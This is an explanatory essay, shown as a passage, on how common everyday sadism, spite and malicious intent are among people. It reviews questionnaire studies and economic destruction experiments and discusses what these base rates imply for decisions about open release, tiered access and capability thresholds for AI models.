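# How common are sadism, spite and malicious intent, and what the rates imply for access to AI

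## What is being counted, and why it matters for AI access

Since the early 2010s, psychologists have been measuring how many ordinary people enjoy cruelty and how many will give something up to hurt someone else. The results bear on a practical problem for AI companies and the governments that oversee them, which is how many people would seek a model's help with serious harm if the model could provide it and a billion people had access.

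OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that its chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than a billion weekly users. At that scale, one in a million is a thousand users, and one in ten thousand is a hundred thousand. Any rule about who may use a powerful model rests on some guess about the share of users who are malicious, even if nobody writes the guess down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that risk assessments before a model's release routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or without evidence. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes (technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time). These describe what an attacker can do, but not how many such attackers exist. That number depends on a base rate, which is the share of a stated population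 that has a trait or does an act, before anyone knows anything about the individual.

### Sadism, spite and malicious intent

Everyday sadism is the enjoyment of causing or watching other people's suffering, in people without a criminal or clinical history. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, argued that researchers had mostly confined sadism to sexual fetishes and crime, although the popularity of violent films, brutal sports and cruel video games suggests it is far more ordinary. Everyday sadists "aren't necessarily serial killers or sexual deviants", Buckels said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain*. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, distinguish direct sadism, where a person causes the pain, from vicarious sadism, where they only watch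 it. Someone who watches street fights online for the injuries, but never hurts anyone, is a vicarious sadist and breaks no law.

Spite is harming another person in a way that also harms oneself. Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, took this definition from biology and economics because the harm to oneself separates spite from selfish, sadistic or merely aggressive behaviour, which may not harm the person who does it. In *On Spite*, McCarthy-Jones contrasts spite, which hurts both people, with the more familiar behaviours of cooperation, which helps both, selfishness, which helps only oneself, and altruism, which helps the other person at one's own expense. Under looser definitions, a person need only risk a loss, or simply gain nothing, so more people count as spiteful.

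Spite does not require pleasure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. In one version, a player who refused an offer of $2 out of $20 got $1 instead, and the proposer lost the other $18. Marcus and colleagues report that anger predicted these refusals better than a sense of unfairness did. A player who angrily gives up $1 to deny a stranger $18 has acted spitefully, but may not have enjoyed it. Spite can also serve other people. Martínez and Maner found in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment* that people with more spiteful personalities were more willing to pay to punish someone else's selfishness.

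Malicious intent is an aim to harm others for any motive, including revenge, ideology, money and pleasure. A fraudster who empties pensioners' bank accounts intends their loss but may feel nothing about it, and would take the same money by an easier route if there were one. Buckels and colleagues made a similar distinction between psychopaths, whose goals are largely instrumental, and sadists, who they predicted would put time and effort into cruelty that brought no other benefit.

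"Malevolence", a word common in writing about long-term risk, is even looser. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it, so it also covers plain indifference. Decisions about AI access depend on malicious intent, so sadism and spite matter only when they lead to it. An estimate based only on those two traits would miss fraudsters who have neither.

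### Four quantities with different denominators

A good deal of confusion about how many people are dangerous comes from treating four separate quantities as if they were one.

| Quantity | Unit | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Trait level | Points on a questionnaire scale | None; the score belongs to one person |
| Endorsement rate | Per cent | People who responded to the statement |
| Attempt rate | Attempts at a named harm | A million people over one year (a million person-years) |
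| Observed misuse rate | Per cent, or cases per million | An AI service's users, accounts or requests in a stated period |

The Spitefulness Scale of Marcus and colleagues measures the level of a trait. Respondents rate 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everybody gets a score, so the share of people who count as spiteful depends on the cut-off, and *What is malevolence?* points out that the usual cut-offs are fairly arbitrary. A high score is also a weak guide to intent. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, a questionnaire study, scores for everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to inflict emotional harm like that in a set of short stories, and at 0.44 with willingness to inflict harm of a more general kind. Correlations of that size leave about four fifths or more of the variation in willingness unexplained. Conduct is even less closely tied to scores.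 Lobbestael and colleagues note that people who score high on sadism scales do not always behave sadistically when they have the chance in a laboratory.

An endorsement rate is the share of respondents who agree with a single statement, for example that they would accept being punched once if someone they disliked were punched twice. Agreeing has no consequences for the respondent and doesn't commit them to a victim, date or method. A person can also agree with one such statement and still score average on the whole scale.

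An attempt rate has to be for a specific harm, because attempts at online fraud are far more common than attempts at mass killing. A million person-years can be a million people over one year or a hundred thousand over ten. The numerator is the number of attempts, so one persistent offender may be counted several times and a cell of five conspirators only once.

The observed misuse rate is the share of an AI service's users, accounts or requests that someone has found to be malicious in a stated period, and its denominator is hard to measure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI now counts may include duplicates, since OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The choice of denominator can also change the rate a good deal. In an invented example,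 a service has a million users, who hold 1.2 million accounts and send 100 million requests a month. A hundred of these people are malicious, each has three accounts and sends 50 malicious requests a month, and the company catches them all. The observed misuse rate is then one in 10,000 people, one in 4,000 accounts or one in 20,000 requests. A real company catches only some of its malicious users, which lowers every version of the rate by an unknown amount.

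An endorsement rate of 1 per cent among a billion users implies that ten million would agree with a questionnaire item, but the number who would attempt harm could be smaller by many orders of magnitude. Yet a low observed misuse rate is poor evidence that few people wish harm, because some misuse goes unseen and some people who wish harm have not yet had a model that could help them.

### How developers control access

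Open release means publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Zhang points out that the developer can then no longer update the safety filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the system down, and that anyone with the weights can train the safety behaviour away. Because a published model cannot be recalled, the relevant population for the base rate is everyone who can get a copy and run it, now or later.

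Under tiered access, the general public gets a restricted version of the AI and vetted users get a more capable or less restricted one. For the vetted users' version, the relevant rate is the one among people who pass the vetting, which may be very different from the rate among the general public.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Companies publish thresholds as if-then commitments, a practice formalized at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nearly all of the published policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer may limit a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, or keep it from the public altogether if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did at first with its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. Thresholds describe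 only the model, although the resulting harm depends on who uses it.

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If a novice would succeed 1% of the time with a search engine and 3% of the time with the model's help, the uplift is two percentage points. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It depends on the uplift, how many people try, and how much damage each success does, so if nobody tries, it is zero whatever the uplift. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because they need an agreed baseline for what people could have done without the model, which is often hard to establish.

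### Why motives matter as well as technology

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argued for studying people along with weapons by comparing two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy the world, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can reach it. Judged on technology alone, B is safer, but if pacifists live in A and psychopaths live in B, A is safer. Because a tool does nothing until someone uses it, Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues for assessing the two together as an "agent-tool coupling".

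The comparison is simpler than any real case because Torres fills each world with one kind of person. A real population is mostly people like those in A, with a few like those in B, and the danger depends on how many of the second kind there are. World A is also less safe than it looks. Torres calculates that if 500 people out of ten billion had a doomsday button, and each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance of disaster within the decade would be about 99 per cent. Good character doesn't prevent such accidents, so even a perfect count of people with malicious intent would understate the danger of handing out a very destructive tool.

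Most terrorists would not deliberately destroy humanity, because their goals require it to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which human extinction would have made impossible. In *Agential Risks*, Torres judged that people with private grievances, such as the two teenagers behind the Columbine school massacre of 1999, were arguably the most numerous of the dangerous types.

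*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a world in which physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom argues that many cities would be destroyed, because in a large enough population there is someone who will do almost anything. He uses the name "apocalyptic residual" for actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". This is spite by the strict definition, but Bostrom lists a mix of motives, none of which is enjoyment of suffering: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

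Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The figure is his judgement and isn't based on any measurement. In his account, the damage is done by people who are in the residual and also have the means, and a society can try to reduce the size of either group.

Bostrom suggested that halving the residual would cut the risk by only something like 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. One user might be able to kill a million people, or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, or hundreds, or many thousands. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere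 across three to six orders of magnitude, there is only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that it falls within that interval. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has proposed shrinking the residual through deradicalisation, but on this reasoning deradicalisation would have to work extraordinarily well to reduce the risk much.

A precise base rate therefore matters more for some harms than for others. If one person could kill everybody, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the decision. Losses from fraud add up case by case, so twice as many offenders means roughly twice the loss. Bostrom also allows an exception for the early years of a dangerous technology, when only a small group, such as the staff of one type of laboratory, can use it. Screening that group could make a real difference for a while.

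AI can increase the number of people who have both the motive and the skill to do harm, without changing anybody's motives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI that made it much easier to kill many people. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that AI would raise a "disturbed loner" to the ability of a trained virologist. Such a person used to have the motive without the skill, and the size of the threat depends heavily on how many of these people there are.

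### From questionnaires to access decisions

An estimate of that number starts with questionnaires, which have reached far more people than any experiment. Laboratory games then test whether people who can hurt someone, sometimes at a loss to themselves, actually do it. The survey answers need correcting in both directions, since some respondents tick the worst box as a joke or without reading it and others hide what they want. The corrected rate still only measures how many people want to do harm, so an analyst needs records of crimes and attacks to judge how often they attempt it. Misuse that AI companies have found among their own users provides a separate check. The analyst can then combine a defensible attempt rate with the number of users, the uplift and the size of the harm to estimate an expected loss. A developer can weigh that loss when setting a capability threshold, deciding whether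 to publish a model's weights, or working out how thoroughly to vet users.

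## Questionnaire evidence on sadism, spite and the wish to destroy

Psychiatrists once proposed defining everyday cruelty as a disorder that a person either has or doesn't have. In 1987 the American Psychiatric Association listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix to its diagnostic manual, among proposed conditions that needed more research. The diagnosis required a person to repeatedly show at least four of eight kinds of cruel, demeaning or aggressive behaviour, including humiliating people in front of others, disciplining someone in their care unusually harshly, and being amused by suffering. Cruelty towards only one person or purely for sexual arousal didn't count. Since amusement at suffering was only one of the eight signs, someone who took no pleasure in cruelty could still meet the definition.

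The association dropped the category from the next edition, in 1994. Little research supported it, and critics worried that violent husbands would use it as an excuse in court. Sexual sadism disorder remains in the manual, but it concerns arousal. No diagnosis covers everyday sadism, so there are no clinical figures for how common it is, and psychologists have relied on questionnaires instead.

### Sadism scales

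Four scales are in wide use. Respondents rate statements about themselves, and researchers add up or average the ratings.

| Scale | Statements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS) | 10 | Enjoying, imagining or having committed acts that hurt people |
| Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies (VAST) | 16 | Direct and vicarious sadism, scored separately |
| Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST) | 18 | Verbal cruelty, physical cruelty and vicarious sadism |
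| Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP) | 9 (8 in a shorter version) | Pleasure in mocking, dominating and hurting people |

Some statements are much more alarming than others. On the SSIS, respondents rate whether hurting people would be exciting and whether they have done it for their own enjoyment. The CAST also covers jokes at other people's expense and a taste for realistic blood in video games. Someone who teases friends and likes gory games will score above the minimum on the CAST without wanting to injure anybody. Several ASP statements are about control, such as mocking people so that they know who is in charge, and a bully who cares only about status could agree with those.

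The samples also make it hard to estimate a base rate from these scales. According to *What is malevolence?*, most studies of dark traits rely on undergraduates or on people who answer online surveys for small payments. Such samples are often good enough for testing whether sadism goes along with, say, aggression, but they are poor for estimating how many sadists there are in a country. Publications on these scales also tend to report averages and correlations but not the share of people who agreed with each statement.

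### The Spitefulness Scale

No questionnaire specifically measured spite until 2014. The diagnostic manual mentions it once, as a symptom of oppositional defiant disorder, which clinicians mostly diagnose in children. The criterion is being "spiteful or vindictive at least twice within the past 6 months", which many adults without any disorder would presumably meet.

To build their scale, Marcus and colleagues wrote 31 one-sentence situations in which the respondent could act spitefully. Doing so would harm the respondent physically, financially or socially, or merely inconvenience them. For example, they might get punched, pay a fine, take longer to leave a parking lot or live with an ugly yard. The researchers then used item response theory, a statistical method, to estimate how well each situation separated more spiteful people from less spiteful ones, and kept the best 17.

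The respondents were 946 students at two American universities and 297 other American adults, who were recruited online and paid $1 each. In both samples, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. The statements worked much the same way for men and women and for ethnic majority and minority respondents, so differences in score between these groups are unlikely to come from the wording alone. Men scored higher than women, and younger people higher than older people.

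Those differences make it hard to estimate from these samples how spiteful Americans are. Women were 79 per cent of the students, which lowers the students' average spite score, but their average age was just under 20, which raises it. The online group was 36 years old on average and 62 per cent female. The mix of ages and sexes matters much less for ranking people, which is what Marcus and colleagues wanted the scale to do. High scorers tended to be more aggressive and less prone to guilt, and to score higher on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends).

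### The Dark Factor

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the rest. A group of psychologists in Germany and Denmark calls the common element the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They define it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others or in order to harm them, while holding beliefs that justify this. In *Dark Factor of Personality*, they used seven samples, with more than 165,000 people in total, to select sets of 70, 35 and 16 statements that measure D. In *Measuring the dark core of personality in German*, Hilbig, Zettler and colleagues (2022) tested the German translation on more than 33,000 people.

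The shortest version, the D16, provides two figures on ordinary people's wish to hurt others. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *What is malevolence?* took the percentages below from a public dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries.

| Answer | Strongly | Less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
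| Would take a punch if someone they disliked received two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Disagree that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Disagree that they find it hard to see someone suffering | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

The dataset comes from *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024), which reports three studies covering more than 66,000 people in 38 countries. The studies found that people with darker personalities lean to the political right. They weren't designed to estimate how common cruelty is. The public files include weights that adjust for how well the respondents represent each country's population, but the percentages in the table are unweighted. They describe only the people who took part, and the share of all adults in those countries could be higher or lower.

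The 16.7 per cent is not the share of sadists, because the statement about hell doesn't mention pleasure and respondents decide for themselves who "some people" are. The father of a murdered child could agree with it while wishing to hurt only the murderer. An atheist can agree without accepting any real harm to themselves. The scale's developers put the statement under a theme of resentment and the rationalisation of immoral impulses, not under sadism. The statement they put under sadism is about discomfort at hurting people, but someone who feels no such discomfort may be callous without enjoying the hurt they cause.

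The punch item is easier to interpret. The respondent only has to dislike the victim and gets hurt too, so agreement fits the strict definition of spite. But two punches do little harm, so agreement is weak evidence that anyone would want to see a stranger maimed.

Far fewer people give dark answers across a whole questionnaire. More than two million people have taken a Dark Factor survey on the researchers' website, and about 3 per cent of them have an average score of 4 or more, where 4 is the score for choosing the second-darkest answer to every statement. Agreement with the statement about hell is between five and six times as common as a score that high, and agreement with the statement about punches is roughly seven times as common. The comparison is only rough because the website's visitors chose to test themselves. In one sample from the site, half the respondents were men, the average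 age was 30, and respondents came from over 100 countries.

Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running, nationally representative household survey, has a better sample but only one relevant statement: "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong." In 2021, about 12 per cent of respondents chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale. This statement is about conduct after a provocation, whereas those in the D16 table are about wishes and feelings. A rate of 12 per cent in a representative sample makes it believable that a sizeable minority has vengeful inclinations, but it doesn't show that one adult in eight would hurt an innocent person.

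### Comparing countries

Larger surveys have since compared countries. A 2025 study described in the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* used Dark Factor data from 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 144,000 in the United States. Scores were higher in Indonesia and Mexico than in Denmark and New Zealand, and higher in Louisiana and Nevada than in Utah and Vermont. Places with higher scores had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence, though the University of Copenhagen calls the link moderate. Another web survey, described in PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*, covered 247,981 people in 75 countries. Its respondents were visitors to a personality-test website, and it did not measure sadism.

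Studies of this size can detect small differences in average scores, but averages don't show how common extreme scores are, and the extremes matter most for serious harm. Two countries with the same average could have very different numbers of people at the extreme. A large sample also doesn't remove self-selection bias. If the people who choose to take an online test of dark traits are mostly young men in one country and mostly middle-aged women in another, the comparison will be skewed.

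Translation can also distort the comparison. Before comparing two countries, researchers need to check that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers in both languages. *Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Tetrad Across Cultures and Genders* tested this with German and American participants, using a 28-item scale that covers sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Some of the statements didn't measure the traits in quite the same way in the two groups. Similar differences could affect a ranking of 183 countries, so it deserves considerable caution.

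### How the cut-off sets the prevalence

Psychopathy has the best-developed prevalence estimates of any dark trait, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure it. The term covers callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, usually together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults from North America, Europe and Australia. *What is malevolence?* reports that they put the prevalence among adults in general at 4.5 per cent across all instruments, but at 1.2 per cent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the standard clinical tool.

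A questionnaire and the checklist pick out somewhat different people. For the checklist, a trained assessor uses an interview and the person's records to rate 20 features from 0 to 2. The usual cut-off in North America is 30 points out of 40, but European researchers have often used 25. Only eight of the features are narrowly about callousness and manipulation, so someone with the maximum on all eight and zero on the rest would score 16, well below either cut-off. Critics object that the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behaviour. This is a real defect for estimating misuse, because a callous person with a clean record could do harm too. But a record of antisocial behaviour is evidence that a person acts on their impulses, which a self-description can't provide.

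Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 7.9 per cent for all instruments and from 0 to 3.7 per cent for the checklist, so a true rate of 3 per cent would be compatible with both. Sanz-García and colleagues found a higher prevalence, 12.9 per cent, in samples from certain occupations, which included managers, executives, procurement staff and advertising workers.

Narcissistic personality disorder is an even clearer example. Two research teams used the same answers from an American survey of 43,093 adults, but their rates differed sixfold because they defined the disorder differently. Trull and colleagues (2010) counted people who had at least five of the nine symptoms, at least one of which caused problems at work or in their social life, and got a rate of 6.2 per cent. Winsper and colleagues (2020) required every qualifying symptom to cause distress or impairment,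 and got 1.0 per cent.

Sadism and spite have no conventional cut-off score. Dark traits seem to vary by degree across the whole population, with no gap in scores that separates sadists from everyone else. A researcher can still label the top 5 per cent of scorers in a sample as sadists, but the rate will then be 5 per cent in any sample, whether of monks or prisoners. It is better to report what share of people agree with a specific statement, such as that they have hurt people for enjoyment.

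### The wish to see society burn

A few researchers have measured a wish for destruction on the scale of a whole society. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux developed a questionnaire for the "Need for Chaos", a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of the established order. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) reports nationally representative surveys that used this questionnaire in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019. The surveys included about 5,000 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a little over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population.

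Respondents rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that society should be burned to the ground, and another was about sometimes having an urge to destroy beautiful things. Arceneaux and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, instead of choosing a cut-off. Four groups fitted the data well.

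| Country | High Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| United States | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |

Arceneaux and colleagues add the Rebuilders to the High Chaos group and conclude that 15 to 19 per cent of people crave chaos to some degree. That figure is much too high as an estimate of how many people want to do harm. The Rebuilders averaged above the neutral point of 4 on only two statements, one about letting political and social institutions burn and the other about tearing them down to start over. They averaged 3.9 on burning society to the ground, which is slight disagreement, and 1.3 on destroying beautiful things, which is close to the lowest possible answer. Many committed revolutionaries and a fair number of frustrated voters would probably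 answer this way.

The High Chaos group, by contrast, had averages between 5.7 and 6.6, with the highest for destroying beautiful things. These respondents also tended to agree that they get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries, which is vicarious sadism, and that they fantasise about a disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again (both 6.1). If their answers are sincere, between 3 and 10 per cent of adults in these countries like the idea of destruction for its own sake.

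That range is probably less reliable than the sample sizes suggest. One polling company, YouGov, ran the American and British surveys, and another ran the Canadian and Australian ones, which produced the two highest figures. The gap between 3 and 10 per cent may partly reflect how the two companies recruit respondents. The High Chaos group is also small, at roughly 150 people in Britain and a little over 100 in Canada. Because agreement with any of the seven statements counts towards chaos, a respondent who carelessly agreed with everything would be placed in this group. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set aside the Medium Chaos group for a related reason. Its members tend to pick the midpoint on other scales too and, in the United States and Britain, to admit that they don't always take surveys seriously.

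Arceneaux and colleagues regard the Need for Chaos as continuous, both in theory and in their data, and use the four groups to describe different patterns of answers. The statistical model assigned people to the groups very cleanly, with a classification score of 98.5 per cent, but the method can divide a continuum into groups even where there are no separate kinds of people. The groups therefore don't establish the natural dividing line that the sadism scales lack.

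The researchers think the wish for chaos comes from thwarted ambition. People who crave status but feel shut out of it, they argue, come to see chaos as a quicker way up than the normal social ladder. This would explain an earlier finding that the wish is more common among people on middle incomes than on low ones. Men and younger people were more likely to be Rebuilders or in the High Chaos group in all four countries. People on the right were also more likely to be in the High Chaos group, although Arceneaux and colleagues describe chaos-seekers as a mixed set of malcontents without a common political programme. If thwarted ambition is the cause, the rate could rise or fall with economic and political conditions, and a figure from 2018 may not hold today.

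### Eternal punishment

Some people want others to suffer extremely because they think it is just. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes an online survey on this in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults and kept the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. One statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were about building a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

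In the American and British samples, 18 to 20 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, compared with 51 to 57 per cent in the other four countries. Many of these people contradicted themselves elsewhere, so the researchers focused on those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who answered that at least 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves it.

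The extra conditions cut the rates a great deal. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The share who answered consistently was roughly 10 to 14 per cent in the United States and 16 to 19 per cent in China, depending on which of the three statements is used. The rate fell most steeply in Pakistan, where 51 per cent endorsed eternal punishment by saying they wanted to create hell. Only 25 per cent also chose "forever" in another question, and only 10.5 per cent gave both answers and thought that at least one person in a hundred deserved it.

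Even the stricter figures are hard to apply to whole populations. The researchers kept only about a third of their respondents, and only 13 per cent in Pakistan, and all were people paid to take online surveys. In the American sample behind the main results, 39 per cent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent in a second American sample that was closer to national surveys on this point. Hell may also mean different things to respondents in different religions and languages, so the figures are not good evidence that Chinese people are crueller than Americans.

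Sadism doesn't seem to be the main reason people want hell to exist. Scores on the eight-item version of the ASP, which the researchers chose because none of its items is about people deserving to suffer, correlated at only 0.25 with wanting hell to exist. Agreement with several statements about dogmatism and group loyalty correlated slightly more strongly. The highest correlation, 0.37, was for the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. People who hold such views may think of themselves as thoroughly decent, and a sadism scale would often miss them.

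Many respondents were probably just expressing disapproval of evil people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concedes that people hurrying through a paid survey may treat the question as little more than a chance to do that. But the paper argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on such a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, with no further effort or resolve needed, because the AI would ask people what they want and then carry it out. It sees this as continuing an old trend in which weapons have put increasing distance between killers and victims. It suggests that the crew that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably couldn't have killed the city's civilians by hand.

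## Experiments in which people can harm others

Besides asking people about cruelty, researchers have given them real or apparent chances to harm others and counted how many did so. Psychologists usually stage the harm and deceive participants into thinking it is real. Economists, whose field's conventions rule out deception, let participants destroy one another's actual earnings.

### Killing insects and blasting noise

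Buckels and colleagues ran two experiments with psychology students, who took part for course credit. They told students that the first experiment was about personality and tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to pick one of four unpleasant tasks: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Next to it were three cups, each holding a live pill bug and labeled with the bug's name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie). Unknown to the students, a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, and none of the bugs was hurt.

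Of the 71 students with usable data, 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs, 27 per cent to help, 34 per cent to clean toilets and 13 per cent to endure the ice water. The researchers deliberately left out any neutral or pleasant task, because most people would have chosen it. A student who couldn't face the toilets or the ice water had to choose the bugs, so the results don't show that a quarter of students like killing.

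More sadistic students were more likely to choose the killing, but the evidence is thin. After adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and other dark traits, the researchers estimated that the odds of a more sadistic choice were 3.4 times as high for each extra point on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale. The 95 per cent interval ran from 1.1, which is hardly any difference, to 10.8. Without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, the association was not statistically significant. Sadism scores were unrelated to how easily students felt disgust, so being hard to disgust doesn't explain the result.

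High scorers who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who chose another task. This fits a sadistic motive, but the researchers measured pleasure only afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether the killing had increased it. In a later experiment, 120 people did a bug-grinding task and a noise-blasting task, and rated their pleasure before and after. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* reports that 11 per cent felt more pleasure after grinding the bugs and 20 per cent after blasting someone with noise. Some of them may only have been relieved to finish.

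In the second experiment by Buckels and colleagues, also with 71 students, each student played a game of fast reactions against what they thought was another student in a different room. In each of eight rounds, both players chose a level of white noise from 0 (none) to 10 (90 decibels), and the winner could blast the loser with it for up to five seconds. Every student won six rounds. The opponent was fictitious and always chose 0, so any student who used the noise did so unprovoked.

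Of the students, 32 could use the noise just by pressing a key. Both the more sadistic and the more psychopathic of them chose stronger blasts (correlations of 0.57 and 0.62). The other 39 had to count how often a letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text before each time they used the noise. How often they did this correlated at 0.40 with sadism and 0.22 with psychopathy. Buckels and colleagues concluded that, among people with dark personalities, only sadists will work for the chance to hurt someone innocent. If so, sadism would matter a good deal for serious misuse, which usually takes effort.

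But the published statistics imply that only 27 of the 39 students were in the analysis behind that conclusion. After adjusting for gender and the other dark traits, the link between sadism and working for the noise had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Without adjusting for gender, it was 0.14. With so few students, the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

Later work supports the general link between sadism and a taste for cruelty more than it supports the claim about effort. In *Behavioral Evidence of Everyday Sadism in a Novel Sample of Chilean Students*, Córdova, Delgado and Fernández (2018) had 30 students rate material such as a cartoon game about a frog in a blender and clips of painful stunts. Amusement correlated at 0.50 with sadism scores, but no student had the chance to hurt anybody. Thomas and Egan (2022) pooled studies of actual aggression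 in *A systematic review and meta-analysis examining the relationship between everyday sadism and aggression*, but a pooled correlation can't show how many people would hurt a stranger.

### Money burning

The economists' games come closer to measuring a base rate, because every player is free to leave the others alone. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, most of them students, into anonymous groups of four. The players first won or lost money by betting. In each group, the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got bigger stakes and an extra gift, and everyone knew it. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at a price that varied between groups from 2p to 25p for each pound destroyed.

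Suppose that destroying £1 of another player's money costs 25p, and a player with £6 faces a favoured player with £11, which were roughly the average holdings. If the poorer player spends £1 to destroy £4, they end up with £5 and the favoured player with £7, so the gap shrinks from £5 to £2. At 2p per pound destroyed, the same damage would cost 8p.

A purely selfish player would never burn other people's money, yet 62.5 per cent did, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price had no clear effect on how many people burned, although at 25p they destroyed about 44 per cent less than at the lower prices. Confusion explains little of this. Zizzo and Oswald explained the rules aloud to about half the groups, and in those groups 58 per cent of the players who seemed to understand the rules still burned.

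Much of the burning looks like resentment of unearned wealth. Players mostly targeted the richest, and those who had missed out on the gifts burned gift money far more readily than money that others had won by betting. Favoured players burned money because they expected to be attacked. One who struck first wrote afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players". Because Zizzo and Oswald created the unfairness that players responded to, 62.5 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people would burn a stranger's money without a grievance.

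People will pay to act on grievances other than envy of wealth. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of destruction experiments, describes a recent money-burning study in which people gave up money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a large language model for a task, apparently because they objected to the shortcut.

### Joy of Destruction

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, tried to remove these grievances. In their game, Joy of Destruction, two anonymous players receive amounts that are equal on average. Both decide at the same time how much of the other's money to destroy, and neither can gain by destroying it.

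In the original game, players could destroy each other's money for free. A later version by Abbink and Herrmann charged them a fifth of the damage they did. Suppose two players have £10 each, and each can pay £1 to destroy £5 of the other's money. If neither does, both keep £10. If only one does, that player ends with £9 and the other with £5. If both do, each ends with £4.

| | B leaves A's money alone | B destroys |
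|---|---|---|
| A leaves B's money alone | A £10, B £10 | A £5, B £9 |
| A destroys | A £9, B £5 | A £4, B £4 |

Whatever B does, A ends up £1 poorer by destroying.

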